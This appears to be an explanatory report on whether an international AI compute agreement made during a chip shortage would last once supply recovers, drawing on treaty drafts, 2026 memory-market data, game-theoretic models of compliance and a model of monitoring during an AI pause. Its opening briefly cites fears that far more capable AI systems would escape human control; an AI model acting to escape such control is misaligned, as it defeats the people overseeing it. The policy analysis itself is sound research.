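# Would an international AI compute agreement made during a chip shortage survive the recovery of supply?

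## What a compute limit restricts and why a chip shortage can make it cheap

An international AI compute agreement would be a deal between states to limit the computing power, or "compute", used for artificial intelligence. Nearly all of this compute comes from specialised chips in data centres. No state has signed such an agreement, but several research and advocacy groups published drafts in 2025, mostly because they fear that AI systems far more capable than people would escape human control.

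A government that cannot get many more chips gives up little by promising not to add many, so a shortage can look like a good time to sign a compute agreement. Once new chip factories open, the same promise forbids things the government could do and may badly want to do, so it has to decide again whether the promise is worth keeping. The size of this change depends on exactly what the agreement limits and what kind of shortage the parties faced when they signed.

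### Chips, fabs and the installed base

Developers train an AI model by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs improve. This is all arithmetic, so a training run is usually measured by its total number of operations, counted in FLOP. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full treaty text, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and uses Nvidia's H100 chip as its unit of hardware. By its figures, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. At that rate, 10,000 H100s would perform 10^24 operations in about 28 hours.

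Very few fabs, the factories that make semiconductors, can make AI chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest patterns on them. An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that sit beside the processor and feed it data. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists only three HBM producers: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Serious trouble at any of these firms would soon cause a shortage everywhere.

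Each year, fabs add new chips to the installed base, meaning all the AI chips already in use. Koopmanschap and Barten put that base at 20.2 million chips worldwide, based on a count by the research group Epoch AI. A shortage reduces the number of new chips but leaves the installed ones running. Even with no new chips, the base would shrink only gradually, since an AI chip typically works for a few years.

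### Runs, stocks and factories

An agreement could cap the size of a single training run, the stock of chips a party holds, or the number of chips fabs produce. Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals and found numerical thresholds in four: the MIRI draft, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*.

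| Draft | Ban on training runs above | Ban on processing speeds above | Cap on chip production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | 10^24 FLOP | none | optional |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | none | yes |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP per second | no |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP per second | no |

The highest run limit is a thousand times the lowest, so "compute limit" covers very different policies. The two ceilings on processing speed equal the combined rated speed of roughly 10,000 and 100,000 H100s, respectively.

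A limit on training runs still lets a party buy chips and use them to run the models it already has, while a limit on stocks or production restricts the hardware itself. Scher and colleagues propose no cap on the total stock, but they would require parties to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into declared facilities that inspectors can visit. Under their proposal, an Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, could also limit yearly chip production to a level that replaces ageing chips and allows "modest expansion".

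Their reason is breakout, in which one party exceeds the limit, secretly or openly, while the others still comply. The more chips a party can make, the less time the others have to respond. For the same reason, the draft rules are stricter for chipmaking equipment than for chips. A chip is obsolete in a few years, but a fab keeps producing new ones. A country could also join the agreement, build up a supply chain and then withdraw.

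The number of operations is also only a stand-in for capability, which is the real concern. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls to a third every year. If so, a run of 10^24 FLOP two years from now would match a run of 9×10^24 today. A fixed FLOP limit therefore allows more capable models over time, which is why the MIRI draft also restricts research on algorithms.

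### Disruption and demand

A compute limit is slack for a party if it is at or above what the party could do anyway. It is binding if it stops the party from doing something it could and would otherwise do. Whether a chip shortage makes a limit slack depends on what caused the shortage.

In a supply disruption, such as when an earthquake, blockade or war shuts down fabs, the installed base of chips hardly grows. In a demand-driven shortage, fabs run at full capacity and output rises, but orders rise faster. Buyers face long waits and high prices in both cases. The difference matters a lot for a cap on growth, because only a disruption removes the growth that the cap would forbid.

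Suppose a party has 100 units of compute and accepts a cap of 120 during a disruption. It can add 10 units a year until new fabs open in year 3.

| Year | Units it could add | Total without the cap | Total under the cap | Units forgone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 110 | 110 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 120 | 120 | 0 |
| 3 | 100 | 220 | 120 | 100 (45%) |
| 4 | 200 | 420 | 120 | 300 (71%) |

For the first two years, the cap does not reduce the party's compute. In year 3, when supply begins to recover, it removes 45 per cent of the compute the party could otherwise have had, and in year 4 it removes 71 per cent. The cap becomes more restrictive because new factories open, without anyone rewriting the agreement or behaving badly.

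In a demand-driven shortage, the same party might order 100 units a year and receive 50. By the end of year 1 it could have 150 units, so the cap already rules out 30 of them (20 per cent), and by the end of year 2 it rules out 80 of 200 (40 per cent). This loss matters even though chips are expensive in a shortage, because buyers who keep ordering at several times last year's price are showing that the chips are worth at least that much to them.

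The example is crude. It counts every unit equally, though the four-hundredth may be worth less than the hundredth, and it leaves out what the party gains when its rivals accept the same cap. Also, "free for two years" describes only when the losses occur. A careful government that can see new fabs under construction will count their output before it signs, so it will expect the later losses from the start.

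### A threshold below existing practice

A chip shortage does very little to reduce what developers give up under a limit set far below the compute they already use. MIRI's threshold of 10^24 FLOP is an example. Scher and colleagues report that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used about 3×10^24 FLOP to train its V3 model and that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5×10^24. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had passed the threshold. Scher and colleagues deliberately set it below the level at which they expect danger, to leave some room for better algorithms.

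The gap has probably grown since. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 Epoch AI analysis, which estimated that the compute used to train frontier models grows by a factor of four to five each year. A developer that trained at 5×10^24 FLOP in mid-2025 and kept up that pace would have reached 2×10^25 or more by mid-2026, at least twenty times the threshold. This figure extrapolates a trend, and actual runs may have been larger or smaller.

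Such a limit is burdensome because it restricts chips that are already installed. Anyone with 10,000 H100s can exceed 10^24 FLOP in little more than a day, and would still have those chips if Taiwan lost every fab. The losses would therefore begin when the agreement was signed, whether or not there was a shortage. Scher and colleagues list forgone benefits from better AI, losses to industry and financial markets, and the end of the American technological lead among the downsides of their plan. Existing models could keep running, which would limit the harm to the public, who would keep their current services but lose the improvements.

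A limit of 10^27 FLOP would be less restrictive. That is 200 times the compute used to train gpt-oss-120B, and 100,000 H100s would need almost four months for a single run of that size. The limit might not constrain a party with fewer chips for as long as a disruption kept its stock from growing. So during a shortage, parties would give up little by accepting a cap on growth or a high threshold. They would give up more under the MIRI threshold, and probably also under the 10^25 FLOP limit of Al Ramiah and colleagues, which a developer on the trend described above would have passed by mid-2026.

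### The memory shortage of 2026

The chip shortage in 2026 is a shortage of memory, and demand is driving it. The market research firm IDC (2026) attributes it mainly to AI data centres' demand for memory growing faster than manufacturers add capacity. It also mentions "deliberate supply discipline", meaning that producers prefer profit to volume. *AI Has a Memory Problem*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the data centres' share of world memory output in 2026 at roughly 70 per cent. Producers have moved capacity from ordinary DRAM, the working memory of computers, to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which uses more wafer area for the same amount of memory.

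The contract price of a common DRAM chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Team Group CEO warns memory crisis could reach point*. The head of Micron's Japanese subsidiary told Nikkei that buyers get only about half the DRAM they ask for, even though the company's Hiroshima plant runs day and night, as TuttoTech's *La carenza di memorie DRAM peggiorerà secondo Micron* (2026) reported. The Taiwanese research firm TrendForce still expects clear growth in DRAM output every year from 2026 to 2028, according to UDN's *TrendForce：兩因素影響2028年DRAM合約價走跌風險升溫*.

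A cap on chip stocks or chip production would therefore become restrictive almost immediately if states agreed to it under present conditions. It would also conflict with existing contracts, and a production cap would cut into memory that customers have already partly paid for. Micron has sold 75 per cent of its planned DRAM output for 2027, TuttoTech reports, and has signed 26 multi-year deals worth $32 billion in advance payments and financial commitments. Many of these deals oblige customers to pay for the agreed volumes whether or not they take delivery. Some of the newer ones run beyond 2031, according to ABC Money's *Micron’s Memory Supply Shortage to Persist to 2028, Buyback Returns* (2026).

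Rising memory prices complicate this. In August, TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) projected that the big cloud companies would raise their capital spending by 98 per cent in 2026 and by another 50 per cent in 2027, with memory's share rising from 47 per cent in 2026 to 68 per cent in 2027. If their 2025 spending is set at 100, the total would be 198 in 2026 and 297 in 2027, but spending on everything except memory would fall from about 105 to 95. Much of the extra money would go to more expensive memory, while spending on processors, buildings and power would drop. If that projection is right, the installed base may grow more slowly in 2027 than the headline spending suggests, and a cap would prevent correspondingly less growth, though such a slowdown would still be far from a disruption.

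### When supply might recover

Forecasts of when the shortage will end differ, largely by who makes them. SK Hynix expects the shortage to peak in 2027 and last through 2030, according to TechSpot's *SK Hynix predicts memory crunch will peak in 2027* (2026). *Memory squeeze set to tighten through 2028, Micron says* (Swain, 2026) reported a similar forecast from Micron at the start of October. About two months later, Micron's chief executive told investors again that 2027 and 2028 would be tighter than 2026, with no clear date for supply to catch up. The head of Team Group, a Taiwanese memory firm, does not expect supply to match demand before late 2028, according to *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad* (Herbst, 2026).

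Analysts who do not sell memory are more optimistic that the shortage will ease. The Beijing consultancy Sigmaintell expects the gap between supply and demand to narrow significantly in 2027, according to Chiang (2026), in *Sigmaintell*. In late November, TrendForce forecast that contract prices for conventional DRAM would level off in the second half of 2027 and fall from the first quarter of 2028. In its pessimistic case, prices start falling one quarter earlier. Wang (2026), in *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand*, had already raised the possibility of oversupply in July.

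Digitec's *Trendforce*, an article from a Swiss electronics retailer, explains part of the disagreement between TrendForce and the memory manufacturers. TrendForce drew on signs of weaker buying that had appeared only since the start of the fourth quarter. Its forecast covered prices for conventional DRAM, whereas the manufacturers were talking about all memory, including HBM. Manufacturers also bargain from a stronger position when customers expect scarcity, and the head of the computer maker Acer has accused them of hyping it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim*. Digitec still finds it hard to reconcile falling prices in early 2028 with Micron's expectation of a much tighter market that year. Since AI chips depend on HBM, a forecast for conventional DRAM applies to them only indirectly.

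The price of memory is the wrong measure of the pressure on a compute agreement, because it can fall for two different reasons. If new fabs open, the installed base can grow quickly, and a cap makes its members give up more. If buyers lose interest, a cap makes them give up less, since fewer people want the chips it forbids. TrendForce gives a mixture of reasons, including a good deal of weak demand. Makers of consumer electronics cannot absorb further price rises, Chinese cloud companies have cut their orders, and American data centres face limits on electricity and perhaps less political support after the November elections. A price drop in 2028 could therefore accompany either a supply recovery or a slump in demand, and only a supply recovery would put real pressure on a compute limit.

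How quickly supply recovers depends on how quickly manufacturers can build fabs. *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, estimates that building and equipping one takes at least two years. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* puts the time from concept to volume production at five years. The two estimates are broadly consistent because they count from different starting points. A new memory fab costs $15–20 billion, according to CSIS, and the industry is wary of spending that much when demand might collapse. Still, the plants begun in response to the current shortage should come online by 2028. CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch* forecasts no relief from SK Hynix's new sites before late 2027.

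Construction times also suggest, as a first guess, that a cap would require little sacrifice for two to five years after a disruption if the lost fabs had to be replaced. The loss of Taiwan's output, the most important case because of TSMC, could make that period shorter or longer. After a blockade that left the buildings and machines intact, production might resume fairly soon. After a war, other countries would have to rebuild an industry in which one company makes the key machines and skilled labour is likely to be the next bottleneck, as TechInsights warns.

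### The state of the talks

Any serious compute limit would need both the United States and China. As of late November 2026, they are talking about AI but have not agreed to such a limit. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that in September Donald Trump and Xi Jinping decided to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular exchange, which the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Before the November round, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

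The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Bessent said afterwards that they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that rely on AI, though the broadcaster VOA notes that no written statement contains this. Trump has said he opposes any "globalist regulation" that would control or stifle AI.

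Chips came up mainly as a point of dispute. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* observed that China's official summary of the meeting left them out. In the same week, the US Commerce Department tightened its export controls to keep Chinese firms from using advanced American AI chips through data centres in third countries. Export controls are no substitute for an agreement, because they restrict Chinese compute without China's consent, but they do affect how much each side would give up under one. A country that cannot buy the best chips for political reasons faces something like a shortage of its own, so a common cap could begin to restrict the United States long before it restricted China. The end of China's shortage would depend as much on US policy as on chip production. Trump told Fox News that week that Nvidia's Blackwell chips might go on sale to China in two or three years, once they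 are no longer the most advanced.

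## Theories of why states keep or abandon limits when costs rise

No court can make a government keep a compute agreement, so the agreement lasts only while each party expects to do better inside it than outside. Theorists usually study this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by cheating while the other cooperates, but both do worse if both cheat than if both cooperate. Players who meet only once both cheat, but cooperation can hold if they meet year after year, because a party that cheats this year may lose the other's cooperation in every later year.

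### The condition for keeping a limit

In a prisoner's dilemma, a party's yearly payoff is C if both sides comply, R if both race, and T if it breaks out while the other side still complies. T is larger than C, and C is larger than R. In this model, a single breakout also ends the agreement for good, so both sides race from the following year. The weight on the future, w, is what a payoff next year is worth compared with the same payoff now.

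A party that complies every year gets C + wC + w²C and so on, which adds up to C/(1−w). A party that breaks out gets T once and R every year after that, or T + wR/(1−w). Compliance pays if

C/(1−w) ≥ T + wR/(1−w),

which simplifies to

w ≥ (T−C)/(T−R).

T−C is the one-time gain from breakout. T−R is that gain plus C−R, the amount a party loses each year once both sides race. The table applies the formula to invented payoffs.

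| Situation | C | T | R | Minimum weight on the future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortage | 10 | 11 | 8 | 0.33 |
| After supply recovery | 10 | 16 | 8 | 0.75 |
| After recovery, racing more dangerous | 10 | 16 | 4 | 0.50 |
| After recovery, racing more profitable | 10 | 16 | 9 | 0.86 |

During the shortage, a party that breaks out can't get many extra chips, so T is only slightly above C. Once new fabs open, it can get many more, which raises T and lifts the minimum weight from 0.33 to 0.75. If the extra chips also make a race more dangerous, R falls to 4 and the minimum falls to 0.5. This is still higher than in the shortage because the gain from breakout has grown sixfold (from 1 to 6), while the yearly loss from racing has only tripled (from 2 to 6). The loss would also have to grow sixfold to bring the minimum back to 0.33. Cheap chips could instead raise R by making a race more profitable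 for everyone. If R reaches 10, the parties no longer prefer the agreement to the race, so no weight is high enough.

The weight on the future reflects both a government's patience and how likely it thinks the agreement is to last. A government might value next year's payoff at 90 per cent of this year's but see a one-in-five chance that an unrelated quarrel will end the agreement. Its effective weight is then 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, which is high enough for it to keep the limits during the shortage but slightly too low afterwards.

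The weight also depends on how quickly the other side can detect a breakout and respond. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, derives the same condition with this delay as an explicit variable. With the payoffs above and a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, by his formula the agreement can survive a delay of up to about 11 years during the shortage. After recovery, the maximum delay falls to a little under 3 years, or about 7 if racing has become more dangerous.

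The delays this formula allows are probably far too long for AI. The formula assumes that a party gains from breakout only until the others respond, and that they can then punish it by racing. If the breakout gives it a decisive advantage first, the punishment comes too late. The others therefore have to act within the response window, the time before the advantage becomes decisive, which shrinks as the cheating party gets more chips.

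### Restraint in a boom

Cartels have a similar problem, since firms that secretly agree to keep prices high can't sue a member for undercutting them. Rotemberg and Saloner (1986), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms*, argued that the temptation to cheat is often greatest when demand is high. In the earlier working paper, *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (1984), firms observe demand each period before setting prices. A firm that slightly undercuts the others captures the whole market but starts a permanent price war. Demand varies at random from one period to the next, so a boom increases the gain from cheating without increasing the profits lost in the later price war.

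Suppose two firms each earn 10 in an ordinary year and could earn 30 in a boom, and a price war would cost each of them future profits worth 20 today. A firm that undercuts the other gains an extra 10 in an ordinary year, which isn't worth a price war, but an extra 30 in a boom, which is. The firms can save the cartel by lowering their price in a boom until each earns 20, because undercutting then gains a firm no more than the price war would cost it. In the main version of the model, the cartel therefore never breaks down, but it requires less restraint in booms. Similarly, the parties to a compute agreement could raise the cap as fabs open, which might keep them in the agreement but would give up part of the restraint.

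Rotemberg and Saloner support their argument with the railway cartel that carried grain from Chicago to New York in the 1880s. Its worst price wars came in 1881, 1884 and 1885, when rail shipments were largest and ice kept the competing Great Lakes route closed for unusually long. In 1883 the lakes were closed for as long as in 1884, but the harvest was 12 per cent smaller and the cartel held. Broader evidence is weaker. *Business Cycles and Oligopoly Supergames*, a study of manufacturing industries, found little sign of price wars in either booms or recessions. Prices in high-margin industries did tend to move against the business cycle, as the model predicts.

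Keohane, in *After Hegemony*, compares international arrangements to the "quasi-agreements" of large firms, which no court enforces but which still help the parties know what to expect from each other. For compute, though, the differences between states and these firms matter more than this similarity. A firm that loses a season's sales can match its rival's price the next season, while a state that falls behind in AI may never catch up. Firms in the model also see all the prices at the end of each period, whereas governments would struggle to count each other's chips. A third difference would help a compute agreement last, because a firm can cut its price in a moment, but a fab takes years to build and is hard to hide.

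The biggest difference is that a supply recovery could last for years, while a boom is temporary. Rotemberg and Saloner acknowledge that a cartel might hold if its members knew that future demand would be high too, because they would then lose more from a price war. But even a long recovery would help a compute agreement in this way only if it made continued restraint more valuable, as in the table row where R falls to 4, rather than just making breakout more rewarding.

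### Acting before the recovery

An agreement that parties expect to fail later may fail now. Suppose two governments each have a weight of 0.6, well above the 0.33 needed during the shortage but below the 0.75 needed afterwards. Both know that new fabs will open in year 3, so they can foresee that the agreement will collapse that year. In year 2, complying yields 10, breaking out yields 11, and a race follows either way, so both break out. Because they can foresee this as well, they have the same reason to break out in year 1. The agreement therefore collapses at the start, even though the limit requires them to give up almost nothing at that point.

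Rotemberg and Saloner suspect that something like this happened to the railways. By midwinter, the railways could roughly predict from the thickness of the ice when the lakes would reopen. A railway that expected high demand, and therefore a price war, had little reason to delay cutting its prices, because the price war was coming anyway. Customers who could store their grain would also wait for prices to fall, which reduced what the cartel could earn in the meantime. Two price wars, in 1881 and 1884, did begin around January.

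The unravelling happens only if both parties know the date, however, so Fearon attaches little practical importance to it. Suppose that in each year of the shortage the fabs have some chance of opening the next year and ending the agreement. Governments with a weight of 0.6 will still comply as long as this chance stays below about 44 per cent, because 0.6 × 0.56 is just above 0.33. Forecasts for the end of the current memory shortage differ by years, so governments signing today would be far from certain of the date. They would become more certain as construction neared completion, so the agreement would probably be most at risk in the last year or two before the fabs opened.

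If the agreement limits only training runs or chip stocks, a party can also prepare for the recovery without breaking it, by building fabs, adding power stations and stockpiling chipmaking equipment. Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether that party is planning a breakout or only protecting itself in case the other side breaks out first. Either way, preparation makes keeping the limit less attractive. If it raises a party's breakout payoff from 16 to 18 and its payoff in a race from 8 to 9, the minimum weight rises from 0.75 to 0.89.

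Even a government that intends to stay in the agreement has a reason to prepare for doing without it. In Fearon's model, the state that loses least from having no deal has more bargaining power, so a party with spare fabs can demand better terms. If the cap is above what a party currently holds, it can partly prepare by adding chips up to the cap without breaking any rule.

### What a good record shows

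An agreement signed in a shortage could easily have a perfect compliance record for its first few years. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, explain why such a record may mean very little. They were responding to the "managerial" school, whose members had found that states usually keep their agreements even though hardly anyone punishes violations. That school attributes most violations to vague wording, lack of capacity or unexpected change, and therefore recommends help, openness and ways to settle disputes.

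Downs and colleagues accept that compliance is high but point out that states choose which treaties to sign. They compare this to a school orchestra that rehearses less but makes no more mistakes, because it has switched to easier pieces. To judge a treaty, one has to know its depth, which they define as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In the earlier example of a party with 100 units of compute and a cap of 120, the depth is zero for two years and then grows quickly once new fabs open. Compliance during those two years is no evidence that states will comply once the cap requires them to hold back.

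Deeper agreements also need stronger enforcement. Downs and colleagues illustrate this with a model of two countries that each start with a 100 per cent tariff. To sustain a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent, each country must threaten the other with two periods of punishment. Even a threat of permanent punishment can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. These percentages come from invented payoffs, so they can't be used to estimate how deep a compute limit could go. But if an agreement's enforcement is only strong enough for a slack limit, the agreement could fail once the limit binds, unless the parties strengthen enforcement in time.

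The arms control record fits the argument fairly well. When the United States and the Soviet Union froze their land-based missile launchers in 1972, the Americans had none under construction and the Soviets could finish those they had begun. The next agreement, SALT II, allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. World trade rules, by contrast, became more demanding in the 1990s, when governments also made it much easier to retaliate against violators.

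The arms treaties at the end of the Cold War are counterexamples, since they made deep cuts with little provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet political system was collapsing, so the old arms race is a poor guide to what would have happened without the treaties. This may well be right, but it makes their theory hard to refute, because nobody can observe what states would otherwise have done. They also concede that changes in technology and relative prices have done more for cooperation than enforcement has. But such changes can undermine cooperation too. Downs and colleagues thought the nuclear non-proliferation regime was weakening because nuclear weapons had become relatively cheaper, and a supply recovery would make chips cheaper in much the same way.

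### Agreeing on terms that will last

In a repeated game, a long future makes an agreement easier to enforce, because parties that care about later years have more to lose by cheating. Fearon shows that it also makes agreement harder to reach. States have to choose a deal before they can enforce it, and each prefers a different version. In his model there are two possible deals, and each side holds out for the one it prefers until one side gives in. The longer the deal will last, the more each side gains from getting its preferred version, and the more reason it has to hold out.

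In one of Fearon's examples, leaders who discount the future by 10 per cent a year have about a 63 per cent chance of reaching agreement within a year, even in the least efficient equilibrium. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, his formula gives a 39 per cent chance, and the average wait rises from one year to two. The result depends partly on there being only two possible deals. Fearon says bargaining theory gives no clear answer when the parties can propose any compromise.

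A shortage makes bargaining easier mainly when governments expect the agreement to be short, and short agreements are the least likely to restrain anyone after supply recovers. A two-year cap that ends before new fabs open would give governments little to argue about, because no likely version of it would restrict anyone much. A ten-year cap would still apply once chips were plentiful, so governments would have to settle now whether each side gets the same amount of compute or a share based on its present stock. The side with fewer chips would have good reason to refuse a share based on present stock.

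Terms that seem fair at signing can also become unequal if one country's fabs open first. Fearon finds that, between equally powerful states, unequal deals are harder to enforce because the disadvantaged side has more to gain by cheating. Instead of breaking the agreement, though, a party whose alternatives have improved can threaten to leave unless the others change the terms, as the United States often did in the trade disputes of the 1990s. A supply recovery could lead to a higher cap or a new division of compute while the agreement stays formally in force.

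### Institutions that outlast their origins

The strongest argument that a shortage-era agreement could last is Keohane's claim that international regimes are easier to maintain than to create. He defines a regime as the shared principles, rules and procedures that governments follow in some area. Setting one up is hard because governments know little about each other's intentions and have to negotiate everything from scratch. Once it exists, officials meet regularly, governments share information more freely, and further agreements are easier to reach. A government that destroys the regime loses these benefits and may be unable to rebuild it.

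Keohane draws on a model of cartels by the economist Oliver Williamson, in which cooperation and communication reinforce each other. Firms start to cooperate only when conditions are very good, but they keep cooperating until conditions get considerably worse. If compute agreements work the same way, a shortage might create conditions good enough to start one, and the agreement could then survive the recovery of supply even if no state would sign it at that point.

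Governments also deal with each other on many issues, so a breach in one area can damage a government's reputation and its bargains elsewhere. If a party that broke out lost an extra 1 a year in trade, R would fall from 8 to 7 and the minimum weight after recovery from 0.75 to 0.67. Keohane considers such links very important. Without them, he writes, a self-interested government would rationally abandon a regime once it had a better alternative.

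According to research on path dependence, the tendency of early choices to become harder to reverse, institutions also gain supporters, because inspectors, officials and firms that have adapted to the rules have a reason to defend them. Owners of existing chips might also defend a production cap, since it would keep their hardware scarce and valuable.

New fabs also have supporters. Memory makers, their workers and customers who have paid in advance would all want the plants to run, and once the huge cost of building a fab is sunk, further production is relatively cheap. Path dependence therefore favours whichever side builds more during the shortage. An agreement that kept companies from starting new fabs would face fewer opponents later than one that limited only training runs, but it would be much harder to sign.

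Both arguments explain why the body that administers a limit survives better than they explain why the limit itself does. Keohane argues that regimes persist because they provide information and make negotiation easier, but he expects governments to change, bend or break particular rules under pressure. A monthly council and a team of inspectors would be just as useful to members if the cap were ten times higher. In his examples, the United States broke the Bretton Woods monetary rules in 1971, but the International Monetary Fund, which oversaw them, survived. Governments that wanted to restrict imports without openly breaking trade rules persuaded exporters to accept "voluntary" restraints. Members of a compute agreement could likewise keep attending regular meetings while the cap became so high or so full of exceptions that it no longer held anyone back.

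Reputation and links to other issues protect the limit because a party that breaks it can lose trust and cooperation on those issues. They offer less protection against a joint decision to loosen the limit. If every party wants more chips after the recovery, they can raise the cap together without harming anyone's reputation.

### Payoffs that nobody has measured

The theories identify which quantities matter, but not their values. Nobody knows what a year of breakout would be worth to the United States or China, or how much worse a race would be than mutual restraint. Downs and colleagues admit that such values are notoriously hard to observe. Fearon complains that most of the real argument in this kind of work goes into deciding what states' preferences are, before the game theory starts.

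Two people with the same information about fabs and the same forecasts of chip supply can reach opposite conclusions because they choose different values for R. Someone who expects an AI race to end in the loss of human control might set R at −100. With C at 10 and T at 16, the minimum weight is then about 0.05, and almost any government would keep the limit. Someone who expects to win the race safely might set R at 12, and with the same C and T, no government would keep it.

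Governments act on their beliefs about R, which could change during the shortage. A serious AI accident might lower their estimate of R, while a few years of safe and profitable progress might raise it. Each government also has to guess what the other believes, since a party that expects the other to break out has less reason to wait. Public statements are a poor guide to these beliefs because, as Fearon notes, governments have reasons to bluff about the least they would accept. A government that wants better terms may claim not to mind a race even if it fears one.

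## A model of an AI pause while computing power grows

Nobody can observe a government's beliefs about a race, but the response window depends largely on hardware, which is easier to model. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates how this window shrinks when two rival countries pause AI research but keep adding chips. Gan concludes that the countries can lose the ability to deter a breakout even if both comply perfectly.

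During the pause in this model, both countries stop making their most advanced AI systems more capable, but they continue safety research and keep using their chips to serve customers. The pause limits research rather than hardware, so the agreement is closer to a cap on training runs than to a cap on installed chips.

### Chips that accumulate during the pause

In the main example, one country (the leader) is six months ahead of the other (the follower) when both pause. The gap in capability stays the same while both comply. If the follower secretly resumes research, the leader has to notice and restart its own programme before the follower overtakes it. The response window is the time the follower needs to catch up, minus any delay in restarting.

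The follower advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, which means picking up methods the leader has already developed. Diffusion supplies 81 per cent of the follower's progress at first, but it slows as the gap closes because there is less left to copy. As a result, the follower takes 12 months to make up a six-month lead.

The follower's own research speeds up as it gets more chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speed grows with the square root of compute, so four times the chips make research twice as fast. A follower that breaks out two years into the pause has the same capability as it did on the first day, but it has 16 times as many chips and its own research runs four times as fast. Extra chips don't speed up diffusion in the model, so the catch-up time falls more slowly than it would if research speed alone determined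 it. It is 12 months for a breakout at the start of the pause, 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 months after two.

The six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time come from *How to pace the US frontier*, which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in August 2026. The group put the American lead over China at four to eight months and guessed that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped. These are informed judgements, not measurements, and the 81 per cent is only the value that makes the model reproduce them.

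Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* makes the same argument about Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a pause between the United States and China. Forethought expects compute to grow about 100-fold by 2033 under that plan and another 100-fold by 2040. It also uses the project's estimate that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, would be about five times as fast with ten times the compute. An explosion that would take a year without this growth would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Under Gan's milder square-root assumption, ten times the compute makes research only 3.2 times as fast.

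### What monitoring must achieve and what it may cost

In Gan's model, the two countries can keep cooperating on the pause only while the least monitoring that would deter a breakout is no more than the most that both would pay for.

The payoffs C, T and R mean the same as in the repeated game, except that each now covers the whole outcome rather than one year. A fourth, S, is what a country gets if it keeps waiting while its rival advances. To calculate them, Gan assumes that survival is worth 1 to each country and full control of advanced AI is worth another 4. The countries split the 4 equally unless one advances while the other waits. The assumed chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both race. Pausing lowers a country's payoff by 0.2, and developing AI lowers it by 0.8.

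- Both pause: C = 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5
- Unanswered breakout: T = 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2
- Both race: R = 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0
- Waiting while the rival advances: S = 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

Monitoring is measured by m, the average number of times a month that inspectors would discover a breakout in progress. If the response window is w months, a breakout escapes discovery for the whole window with probability e^(−mw). The cheating country then gets T. If inspectors discover it in time, the other country restarts its programme, and both get R. Complying is at least as good as this gamble if

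C ≥ R + e^(−mw) × (T − R).

With the payoffs above, deterring a breakout requires the chance of escape to be no more than 1.5/2.2, or 68 per cent. So mw must be at least ln(2.2/1.5) = 0.383, and monitoring must be at least 0.383/w, a minimum that doubles if the window is halved.

Each country gains C − R = 1.5 from cooperation, so it won't spend more than that on monitoring. Gan sets the cost of monitoring at 27 per unit of m, so neither country will choose m above 1.5/27 = 0.0556, or one expected discovery every 18 months. Deterrence requires exactly this much monitoring when the window is 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. If the window is shorter, deterrence costs more than cooperation is worth.

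| Months into the pause | Catch-up time in months | Monitoring needed (m) | Payoff from cooperating, after monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.638 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.491 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.299 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.044 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.699 |

The payoff from a race is 1.0, so cooperation is still slightly better than racing at month 18 but worse at month 24. The two countries can sustain the pause until month 18.9, when the catch-up time reaches 6.89 months. After that, enough inspectors could still deter a breakout, but neither country would be willing to pay for them.

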